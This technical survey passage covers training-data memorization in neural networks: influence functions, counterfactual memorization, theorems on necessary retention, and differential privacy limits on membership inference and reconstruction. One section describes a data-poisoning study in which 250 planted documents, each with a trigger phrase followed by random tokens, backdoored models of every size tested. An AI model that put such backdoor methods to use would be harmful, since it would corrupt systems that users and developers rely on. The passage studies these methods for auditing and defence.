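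Experiments on ImageNet tested a theory that accurate models have to memorize rare examples. For about 32 percent of the images, training on the image made a model at least 30 percentage points more likely to label it correctly. The images for which the increase was close to 100 points were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to text. Counterfactual memorization is the average difference in performance on a document between models trained with it and models trained without it. They measured performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters. Each model made 60 passes through a random quarter of 2.1 million documents.

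On a dataset of news articles, the models correctly predicted 47.6 percent of tokens in their training data and 31.1 percent in unseen articles, but the difference varied widely between documents. A press release written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a page about stock options written from a standard template scored 0.04. The most difficult texts also scored low, because the models couldn't predict them well even after training on them.

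A document with many copies, like the poem with 500, gets a low score even if the model can recite it. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

Counterfactual memorization resembles retained information, since both subtract what a model could predict without the document. If Zhang and colleagues had used code length instead of accuracy, the difference would be an average number of retained bits, with the models trained without the document as reference models. Accuracy is coarser. When the probability of a correct token rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its code length falls by about 0.6 bits, but accuracy stays the same because the model's top prediction was already correct.

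Training hundreds of large language models is infeasible. *Hubble* avoided the need to do so by assigning passages to the training data at random, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) shows that an ordinary training run can serve a similar purpose. It subtracts a model's average performance on text it has not seen from its average performance on a batch it has trained on. The difference equals the batch's average counterfactual memorization if the model would have scored the same on both sets without training on the batch. This average doesn't show how much the model memorized any single document.

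### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight. The method comes from statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) sets out the derivation for language models.

Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average loss J(θ) over N documents. The gradient of a document's loss, written ∇L, lists how fast that loss changes as each weight changes. At the minimum, the gradients of all the documents cancel out, so ∇J = 0. If document m gets a small extra weight ε, the minimum moves to a point where

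∇J(θ) + ε ∇L_m(θ) = 0.

A small move Δθ changes ∇J by about H Δθ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how quickly the average gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the move gives

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L_m.

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on some other text, called the query, gives the document's effect on that text:

change in query loss ≈ −ε (∇L_query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_m.

Setting ε to 1/N adds one more copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes an existing copy.

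Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training documents. The document's loss has a slope of 4, the query's loss has a slope of 3, and the curvature H is 2. Adding another copy of the document moves the weight by −4 / (2 × 1,000) = −0.002, which lowers the query's loss by 0.006. If H were 20, moving the weight would raise the loss on the other documents more, so the weight would move only a tenth as far and the query's loss would fall by 0.0006.

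### What the formula measures in a real network

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and H may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradients don't cancel out and the loss may curve downward in some directions.

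The usual fix is to replace H with an approximation that always has an inverse. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the formula then estimates the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model to fit the document better or worse, with a penalty for changing its outputs on the training data or moving its weights. The result can differ greatly from that of retraining without the document. If the document affected the network's organization early in training, adjusting the finished model would not undo that.

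Even the repaired formula is too large to compute exactly, because the matrix for a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about 2 million. They applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only to the feed-forward layers, and tested their estimates against the adjustment experiment, not retraining. TRAK, another method from 2023, treats the network as a linear function of its weights near their trained values and compresses the gradients by random projection.

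In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) work backward through every step of training to calculate how the final result depends on each document's weight, without using the Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that differentiating through training doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 percent subsets of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.97 when they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. On an image classifier, MAGIC reached 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best older method.

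This accuracy comes partly from asking a different question. Older methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average without the document. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial weights and the order of the data, and predict how one particular model would have turned out without the document. That suits an auditor examining one model, but the auditor also needs the training code, the data and its exact order. The training procedure must also be smooth, so that small changes in the weight given to a document have predictable effects. Many standard procedures are not smooth, though developers can often adapt them.

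The calculation for a single query takes about as much compute as training, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops a version for many queries. When the randomness of training matters, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) estimates how removing documents changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

### Reading influence in bits

Self-influence is a document's estimated effect on its own loss. Grosse and colleagues scale their scores so that an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a training sequence raises the natural log-probability of a text by 1 nat, which equals 1.44 bits. If removing the toy document would raise its own loss by 69 nats in total, its code length would grow by 100 bits. Self-influence therefore estimates how much information the model retains about the document, relative to a reference model trained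 on everything else.

The estimate is least reliable for memorized documents, which are the ones that matter most. When a model predicts every token of a passage with near-certainty, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero. The formula can then give the passage almost no self-influence, even though a model retrained without the passage might need hundreds of bits to encode it. Methods that follow the whole training run have less of this problem because they include the early steps, when the gradient was still large. Many studies also divide each score by the size of the gradient to keep unusual documents from dominating the ranking. These scores can still rank documents, but they no longer measure bits.

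Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to measure a training example's contribution to the weights directly. For a deterministic training procedure, their smooth unique information equals

½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ),

where w and w₋ᵢ are the weights from training with and without example i, and Σ describes the random noise they add to the weights. Suppose the example moves a single weight by 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the example contributes half a nat, or 0.7 bits. Halving the noise raises the figure to 2.9 bits, even though the network is the same.

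Harutyunyan and colleagues propose setting the noise to the amount that gradient descent itself produces near the end of training, which makes the choice less arbitrary. Another option is to give less importance to weights that barely affect the network's output. The result approximates a separate measure of how much the example changes predictions on unseen inputs. To avoid retraining, they treat the network as linear in its weights, which they found accurate for pretrained networks. Mislabeled images contributed more unique information than correctly labeled ones, and removing many of the least informative images barely affected accuracy.

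### Do influence scores find the right documents?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence scores against controlled retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again after removing every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact. One construction involves words such as "anymore", which normally require a negative context. When sentences with this construction were removed, the largest model's accuracy on it fell from 86 to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores for the test cases that the model got right only when trained on the full data.

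On average they did, but the quality of the rankings varied from case to case. Up to 86 percent of the best method's top ten sentences were relevant for one construction, but only 30 percent were for reflexive pronouns, such as "himself". A simple word-matching search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly. For facts, no more than 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as a country and its capital.

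Low scores on this test don't necessarily mean the formula failed. For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, and such sentences may affect the model's answer. Removing the supporting sentences also reduced accuracy on facts by only 3.2 percentage points, so models seem to learn many facts from evidence that is hard to isolate.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical constructions, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5 percent of the training text. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell more than when they removed sentences chosen for similar wording. Influence scores can therefore identify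 groups of sentences that affect accuracy, even when the wording doesn't show the connection.

Results from fine-tuning are less encouraging. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ranked examples by their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the top examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, although influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of such changes. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a much stronger effect than rewriting those in randomly chosen ones. The scores were useful for finding influential examples to rewrite, but an auditor could not have relied on them to predict the effect of deletion.

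Searching for documents that resemble a model's output takes less computation than estimating each document's influence, but it often finds different documents. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents by influence and by word similarity for each of 100 outputs from OLMo2-1B. The top 100 documents in the two rankings overlapped by 11 percent, compared with 0.1 percent expected for unrelated rankings.

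### How unevenly influence is spread

No single training document has much effect on how likely a model is to produce a typical piece of text. Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores above 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) were rare in their 52-billion-parameter model. For the eight queries they plotted, no training sequence scored above 1 nat. The completions contained far more information than that, so the model must have learned to produce them from many sequences.

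Influence is still very unevenly spread. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. But 1 percent of the millions of sequences scanned is tens of thousands. Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the training data and may have missed more influential sequences.

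When a single training example has a large effect on a test example, the two are usually very similar. In the news experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the pairs with the largest effects were nearly identical articles. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of ImageNet images in which training on one image raised accuracy on the other by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9 percent of the test set, and 1,298 of these test images depended strongly on only one training image.

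A few documents can also dominate the results when the rest of the training data has little to do with the subject. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied edits in which a volunteer group added material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then used MAGIC to rank all 236 documents by influence. For questions about animal welfare, the top ten documents were all edits in each of five training runs with different data orders. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten were edits, close to the five expected by chance.

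This shows that the method can connect documents to their subject, but it doesn't show that a few edits can dominate a large model's answers. The edits made up half of the training data, and the other half contained no competing material on animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text, not what it would tell a user. In a separate test, fine-tuning on the edits alone reduced the code length of animal welfare text by about 0.5 bits per token. They describe this text as held out, but their description of the method suggests it was the training text. If so, some of the reduction could come from memorized wording.

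### Large effects from few bits

Changing a model's behavior can require very little stored information. It takes one bit to specify whether a model recommends a particular drug, yes or no, but that bit could affect every conversation about the drug.

Poisoning attacks, in which someone plants documents in the training data to alter a model's behavior, show that a tiny share of that data can have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made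 up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

A larger training set weakened the retention of repeated passages in the *Hubble* experiments, but it made little difference to the poisoning attack. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were about equally vulnerable whether they trained on half or twice the usual amount of text. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

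The random tokens came from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so each carries 17.6 bits, and a poisoned document contains about 11,000 bits of gibberish on average. The model only has to learn the trigger and a rule to produce random tokens after it, not any particular string of gibberish. If the trigger and rule take 100 bits to specify, the attack uses 0.4 bits of capacity per document, and nobody could recover the original gibberish from those bits.

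The measured retention again depends on the reference model. A reference model trained without the poison would predict ordinary words after the trigger, so the poisoned model could save many bits on each document just by predicting random tokens. All 250 documents teach that same rule, so the saving would largely disappear if the reference model were trained on the other 249. For the same reason, removing any one document would probably change the poisoned model very little. A leave-one-out test can therefore find that each document had almost no influence, even though the documents together changed the model's behavior.

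### Stored text with little effect

A model can also memorize a document that has little effect on the model's other predictions. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang counted 18,099 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, but only 1,015 pairs in which such an image strongly affected the prediction for a test image of the same category. So at most 6 percent of the memorized images strongly affected predictions for test images in their category.

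Removing those few examples from the training data lowered accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72 to 45 percent, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in news articles. Documents with low memorization scores usually had little influence on any unseen article, but the largest influence a document had on any such article fell sharply for scores above 0.4. They suggest that many of these high-scoring documents were low-quality text with no useful information. Others may have contained useful information that was irrelevant to every article in the test set. Similarly, a random identifier in a patient's record would have no measurable effect on other text, even if the model could recite it to anyone who supplied the preceding lines.

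## Must an accurate model retain individual documents?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that some memorization is unavoidable whatever the training method, because a model that doesn't memorize rare examples will be measurably less accurate. Feldman and Zhang later tested this theory on ImageNet. Feldman and several colleagues have since proved that, for some tasks, an accurate model must hold nearly everything in many of its training examples. These proofs concern simplified tasks, and their implications for language models are much less clear.

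### The price of ignoring rare examples

Feldman treats data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from particular angles. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. As a result, a sample usually contains exactly one example from each of many subpopulations. These examples are called singletons.

Suppose 1,000 labeled photographs include 100 species that appear once each. Fifty of these species each make up a thousandth of all photographs, and the other fifty each make up a millionth. Suppose the label of one species can't be worked out from the others. A model that memorizes none of the 100 labels will then get about 5 percent of future photographs wrong, almost entirely because of the fifty more common species. Memorizing only those fifty labels would avoid nearly all of these errors. But each of the 100 species appeared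 once, so the sample doesn't show which fifty are more common. The model has to memorize all 100 labels, including fifty that will almost never be useful.

Feldman turns this into a general bound:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once in the sample. In the example, τ₁ is about 0.0005, the average of a thousandth and a millionth. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. Getting all of them wrong would add 8 percentage points to the error. With ten equally common labels, guessing would be right a tenth of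 the time, which reduces the cost to about 7 points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15 percent.

The argument extends to mislabeled examples. If the only example of a subpopulation has the wrong label, the learner cannot detect the error, and that label is still its best guess. When a subpopulation has many examples, the learner can detect a wrong label from the others, and memorizing it would only do harm.

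Labels contain little information. Choosing one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, so labeling the roughly 8,500 singletons in the Zipf example takes about 28,000 bits. A network with 14,000 parameters could hold that at 2 bits per parameter. But a label is useful only if the model can recognize new members of the subpopulation, and that can take far more information.

### From labels to whole examples

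*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) studies how much of a lone example a model needs to recognize others like it. In one of the paper's tasks, every example is a string of d bits that belongs to a cluster. Each cluster has fixed values at a few positions, and the remaining bits of each example are random. The model has to identify the cluster of a new string.

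If each string has 10,000 bits and each cluster fixes the values of 400 of them, a new string matches a training example from the same cluster at about 5,200 positions, made up of the 400 fixed ones and, by chance, about half of the other 9,600. A string from another cluster matches at about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Only about 3 in 100,000 unrelated strings match as well as a typical member, so one stored example is enough to recognize the cluster.

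If the fixed positions were known, a learner could store just 20 of them, at about 14 bits each, and only one unrelated string in a million would match all 20. But the learner can't identify the fixed positions from a single example. If it stores a random half of all positions instead, about 1 unrelated string in 430 matches as well as a typical member of the cluster, and with many clusters to choose from, these false matches cause errors. The learner therefore has to keep a large part of the example, even though 96 percent of it is noise.

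The theorem states that, for any learner close enough to the best achievable accuracy,

I(X; M | P) ≥ c × n × d,

where X is the training set of n examples, M is the model, P is the true distribution of the data, and c is a constant that depends on how close to optimal the learner must be. The condition on P means that the bound counts only what the model adds for someone who already knows every rule of the task, including all the fixed positions. That person has an ideal reference model, so everything the theorem counts is specific to the training examples.

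The proof treats training as communication. One person has a list of single examples and sends a message, which is the model, to another person, who has a new string and must name its cluster. The bound on the message's information therefore applies to every kind of model and every training algorithm.

Another of their tasks is closer to language modeling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string, and a training example is the start of that string, cut off at a random point. The model has to predict the next bit after a different starting stretch. Since the new stretch can end anywhere, any bit of the training example might be the one the model needs. A model within ε of the best accuracy must hold at least

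(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

bits about a lone example, where (d + 1)/2 is the example's average length and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. When ε is 1 percent, this is 86 percent of the example. Brown and colleagues also consider examples in which noise has flipped some of the bits. The learner can't distinguish the flipped bits from the correct ones, so it has to keep those as well.

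These theorems don't guarantee that anyone can extract the retained bits, but Brown and colleagues extracted most of them easily in a test on artificial data. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks on the cluster task, then used only the models' answers to queries to recover, on average, more than 97 percent of the bits of each singleton.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the distribution in advance, since otherwise it could write down the rules and ignore the training data. The sample must also contain many singletons. With 1,000 equally common clusters, a sample of 1,000 examples contains about 368 singletons and one of 2,000 contains about 271, but one of 10,000 usually contains none. The model must be nearly as accurate as the sample allows. Finally, the clusters must be independent, so that studying one doesn't help the learner find the important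 features of another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it.

### How the requirement falls with more examples

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) extends the analysis to real-valued data and to clusters with more than one example. In its main task, a cluster is a set of points, each with d coordinates, scattered around an unknown center, and the model must distinguish members of the cluster from background points.

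The proof starts from the fact that a new member of the cluster is only weakly related to the training examples. For every bit a model holds about those examples, it can therefore hold at most ρ bits about the new point, where ρ is a small fraction. To classify new points accurately, the model must hold some minimum number of bits about them, and so at least 1/ρ times as many about the training examples. Some of those bits describe the center of the cluster, which is legitimate general knowledge, so the proof subtracts them.

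If each coordinate of an example has a correlation of λ with the same coordinate of the center, the result is

retained bits ≥ (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n) × (1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α),

where n is the number of training examples from the cluster and α is the highest error rate allowed. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, λ is 0.2, which is strong enough to learn the cluster from one example, and α is 5 percent. The bound is then about 2,300/n bits.

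| Training examples from the cluster | Minimum bits about all of them together | Average per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 230 | 23 |
| 100 | 23 | 0.23 |

Averaging the examples cancels some of their noise, so each coordinate of the average estimates the center more accurately and the model needs fewer coordinates. In general, when λ is just large enough for the model to learn from one example, the minimum is proportional to d/n. A simple learner that averages the examples and keeps about d/n coordinates comes close to this minimum, as long as n is below about √d.

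The requirement can fall much faster in other tasks. In Brown and colleagues' fixed-position task, each additional example reduces it by a factor of four. The learner can discard every position where the examples disagree, and each new example eliminates about half of the remaining random positions. The fixed positions then make up twice as large a share of what is left, so the model needs only a quarter as many positions to recognize the cluster.

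Retention adds up across clusters. With k equally common clusters, singletons disappear once the sample has somewhat more than k log k examples, and the theorem of Brown and colleagues no longer gives a useful bound. Feldman and colleagues show that for their point clouds, even with around k log k examples, an accurate model must retain close to n × d bits, up to logarithmic factors. Depending on the task, a few extra examples per cluster can therefore reduce retention very little or almost eliminate it.

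### Counting recognizable examples

A total in bits doesn't show how many examples the model has retained. Ten thousand bits could be one long example in full or a single bit from each of 10,000 examples. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional mutual information, a measure that distinguishes these cases. The setup has n pairs of examples, and a coin flip decides which one of each pair goes into the training set. The measure is the number of bits the model provides about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. Each pair contributes at most 1 bit, however long the examples are.

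Attias and colleagues study conditional mutual information in problems with a convex loss, where the learner chooses parameters that do well on average over the data. Ignoring constant factors, about 1/ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the lowest possible loss. They prove that, with enough parameters, every learner this accurate has conditional mutual information of at least order 1/ε² for some distribution of the data. If the loss curves strongly enough, both the number of examples and the lower bound on information fall to order 1/ε.

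A learner that uses no more data than it needs therefore makes a constant fraction of its training set recognizable. Attias and colleagues construct an adversary that identifies this many training examples while almost never flagging a fresh one. The adversary works because an accurate parameter vector has to point toward the average of the data, which the learner can estimate only from its examples. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a very high-dimensional space, so even a slight tilt toward a training example is detectable.

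The bound limits the number of recognizable examples, not their share of the training set. A learner with far more data than it needs can train on a random subset and ignore the rest.

If a model has little information about its training data, by contrast, an adversary can barely tell training examples from fresh ones. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) proves this for models whose conditional mutual information is very small compared with n. For large n, if an adversary flags at least 30 percent of the training examples with a probability of 90 percent, it must also flag nearly 30 percent of fresh examples with a probability of nearly 90 percent or more, so its flags are almost useless. The earlier theorem that the paper improves on implies only that this adversary flags about 11 percent of fresh examples with a probability of at least 18 percent.

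Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) prove that earlier theorem in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* and use it to argue that memorization is not necessary. For the main problem of Attias and colleagues, they show that any trained model can be compressed, by projecting it at random onto a few dimensions and adding noise, so that no adversary can trace its training data. The compressed model has nearly the same gap between training and test performance as the original. But a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can do equally badly on training and test data. The compressed model's parameters also exceed the size limit required by Attias and colleagues' tracing theorem, so the two results don't conflict.

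### Do the theorems apply to language models?

The argument for necessary memorization is strongest for rare facts. If only one web page in the training data gives the founding year of a village school, general knowledge can't supply the year, so a model that reliably answers correctly must have retained it. Feldman and colleagues make a broader case for memorization. A language model is a classifier that chooses the next token, and it represents contexts with similar meanings as nearby points. They argue that these points form clusters, many of which have only a few training examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

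The case for retaining whole documents is much weaker. The training data of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model contains about 45 trillion bits, but the model's estimated capacity is only 28.8 billion bits. Even if the constant in the theorem of Brown and colleagues were 1 percent, the model would have to retain 450 billion bits, about 16 times its capacity. The theorem is correct, so either the model is well short of the best accuracy its data allows, or language doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

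Small models probably miss much of what is in their training data, since larger models recall more obscure facts. Language also isn't a collection of independent clusters. A model trained on a million invoices can learn that an invoice number doesn't help predict the next customer's order, so it can drop details that a learner in the artificial task would have to keep. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far the results showing that accurate models must retain individual documents extend to typical datasets.

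None of these theorems describes the most accurate model of a limited size. Such a model should retain patterns that many documents share instead of isolated details, as Morris and colleagues suggest happens when a network is full. But Feldman's analysis implies that limiting memorization, including by compressing a model, reduces accuracy most for the less common groups in the data.

The tracing theorem of Attias and colleagues is even further from practice. It requires a convex loss, which language models don't have, and at least on the order of n² log n parameters for n examples. For 15 billion documents, that is more than 10²¹ parameters, about a billion times as many as the largest open models have.

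Capacity can limit how many training documents anyone could recognize, but it doesn't for this Llama model, which has about 1.9 bits of capacity per 1,000-token document and needs only 1 bit to record whether a document was in the training set. A small model trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter has an estimated capacity of only 0.06 bits per document. If a coin flip decided which document in each of many pairs was used to train the small model, someone could identify the training document in at most about 64 percent of pairs. If training could use all 16 bits of each parameter, the limit would be about 80 percent.

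Good predictions don't always require a close fit to the training data either. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyzes linear regression with one useful direction hidden among many noisy ones. With 50,000 noisy directions and a useful one that has 100 times the variance of each, a model that fits its training data exactly needs 500 examples to reach a test error of about 0.25. The best linear combination of the training examples reaches the same error with about 15, but it predicts about 26 for those examples when the correct answer is 1. A single pass of gradient descent can produce models of this kind. The poor fit doesn't mean that the model retains little about its training examples, because the model is a weighted sum of them and its extreme predictions would make them easy to recognize.

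Even where the theorems apply, they don't require a model to retain any particular document. In Feldman's Zipf example, failing to fit one singleton adds only about a thousandth of a percentage point to the error, while failing to fit all of them adds about 7 points. A developer can leave out one patient's record with almost no loss of accuracy. Limiting retention for every record at once lowers accuracy much more, which is one reason private training tends to produce less accurate models.

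## Can training guarantee a limit on what each document leaves behind?

Training can guarantee such a limit if it adds enough random noise, which reduces the network's accuracy. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed in 2006, defines this guarantee.

### The definition

Training involves random choices, so a dataset leads to a probability distribution over trained models instead of a single model. Differential privacy compares the distributions from two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M has this property if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

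P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a tighter limit, and δ (delta) is a small probability that the limit fails. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

At an ε of 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If training without a patient's letter has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a model that recites it, training with the letter has at most a 7.4-in-a-billion chance. The same inequality limits membership inference. If a coin flip decided whether the letter went into the training data, nobody could guess the result correctly more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 88 percent, of the time, even if they had every other record.

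### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a neural network privately dates from 2016. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe a single step as follows:

1. Put each record into the batch independently, with probability q.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately and clip it. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C set to 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size.
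3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the total.
4. Use the noisy total to adjust the weights.

Clipping keeps any record from shifting the total by more than C, and the noise helps hide shifts of that size. Random sampling hides a record further, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used it.

Each training step reveals a little more, so the developer has to track the total privacy loss, ε. After T steps, ε is roughly q√(T log(1/δ))/σ. This formula can be far off when σ is small, so developers compute ε with numerical software instead. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees the noisy result of every step. Someone who sees only the final model may learn much less.

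### From epsilon to bits

Suppose an attacker knows every training record but one, and has two candidates, x and x′, for the last. The privacy loss for each possible model is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under x to its probability under x′. Pure differential privacy keeps this loss between −ε and ε.

If the true record is x, most models will point toward x, but some must point toward x′, because neither distribution can give every model a higher probability. The average loss is therefore less than ε. It is highest when training reveals a single yes-or-no answer that is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The average is then

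ε × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) ≤ ε²/2 nats.

This also limits the information about a record that could take many values. That information measures how far the distribution of models under the true record is from the average distribution over all possible records. The average can't be further away than the distribution for the most distant single record. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) proves the ε²/2 upper bound, and *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) gives the exact expression on the left.

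At an ε of 2, the simple ceiling is 2 nats (2.9 bits) and the exact ceiling is 2.2 bits. The table uses the exact expression.

| ε (pure privacy) | Best possible accuracy at guessing membership | Most the model can reveal about one record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 88.1% | 2.2 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 14.4 bits |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 144 bits |

These ceilings don't depend on the length of the document or the size of the network. Unlike the averaging bound, they also hold against someone who has all the other documents. A network that stored the bitwise sum of its documents could not be differentially private, because changing one document would always change the sum.

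### What the small probability of failure changes

Noise from a bell curve has no largest possible value, so private gradient descent can't achieve pure privacy. On rare occasions, the noise makes a record stand out, and the δ in the definition allows for this.

The definition also allows much worse leaks. A procedure that publishes a record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies it even when ε is zero. Cuff and Yu calculate that this reveals, on average, δ times the record's length in bits. For a 3,000-bit document and a δ of one in 10 billion, that is 0.0000003 bits. Because the average grows with the record's length, no formula based only on ε and δ can give a ceiling for records of all lengths.

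A limit is still possible when the secret has only a few possible values. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) proves one for when a coin flip decides whether each document goes into the training data. The model then reveals at most ε²/8 nats per document about these coin flips, plus a negligible term for δ. When ε is 2, that is 0.72 bits. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) proves that allowing even a negligible δ can greatly weaken the limit on total information about the whole dataset.

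Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, avoid the problem by calculating the bits directly from the training settings. For each step, they compare the noise alone with the noise plus the largest possible contribution from one record, which is present with probability q. The difference between these two distributions limits what the step can reveal, and the limits for all the steps add up. When q is small, each step adds about

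q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2 nats.

The result is a ceiling on the average information a record leaves, and an unlucky training run could reveal more.

### Why recovering a record is harder than detecting it

In the table, an ε of 10 gives almost no protection against membership inference, but it still limits what the model can reveal about a document to about 14 bits, far too few to reconstruct one of 3,000 bits.

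Balle and colleagues, who reconstructed images from classifiers' weights, also proved a limit on reconstruction. Under pure differential privacy, an attacker's chance of recovering a record is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. For example, the chance of guessing a random 16-digit number is 10⁻¹⁶. If ε is 10, access to the model multiplies that chance by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises it to at most about 2 in a trillion. The same attacker might still determine with 99.995 percent accuracy whether the record was in the training data.

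The protection depends on how hard the secret was to guess beforehand. An attacker might have the rest of a patient's record and want only the diagnosis, which is one of a thousand equally likely possibilities. At an ε of 10, the limit on the attacker's chance of guessing it correctly is above 100 percent and therefore useless. At an ε of 2, the limit is 0.7 percent.

Chuan Guo and others proved a minimum for the average error of a reconstructed image. According to Hayes and colleagues, this minimum is 1/(4(e^ε − 1)), which is only about 0.00001 at an ε of 10. In their own tests on small color photographs, an attack that used the gradients from every training step, but no list of candidate images, began to work only when ε was between 1,000 and 10,000. At an ε of 10, this attack's error was therefore far above the proven minimum.

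Hayes and colleagues get much closer by deriving a limit directly from the noise. They gave the attacker ten candidate images, one of which was the true record. In one experiment with 100 training steps, they held ε at 4 and δ at 0.00001 while varying how often training sampled each record. With rare sampling, the proven limit on the attacker's success was about 20 percent, and their best attack reached 15 percent. When nearly every step used every record, the limit was 35 percent and the attack reached 32 percent. So two training runs with the same ε and δ can differ considerably in how well they protect a record's content.

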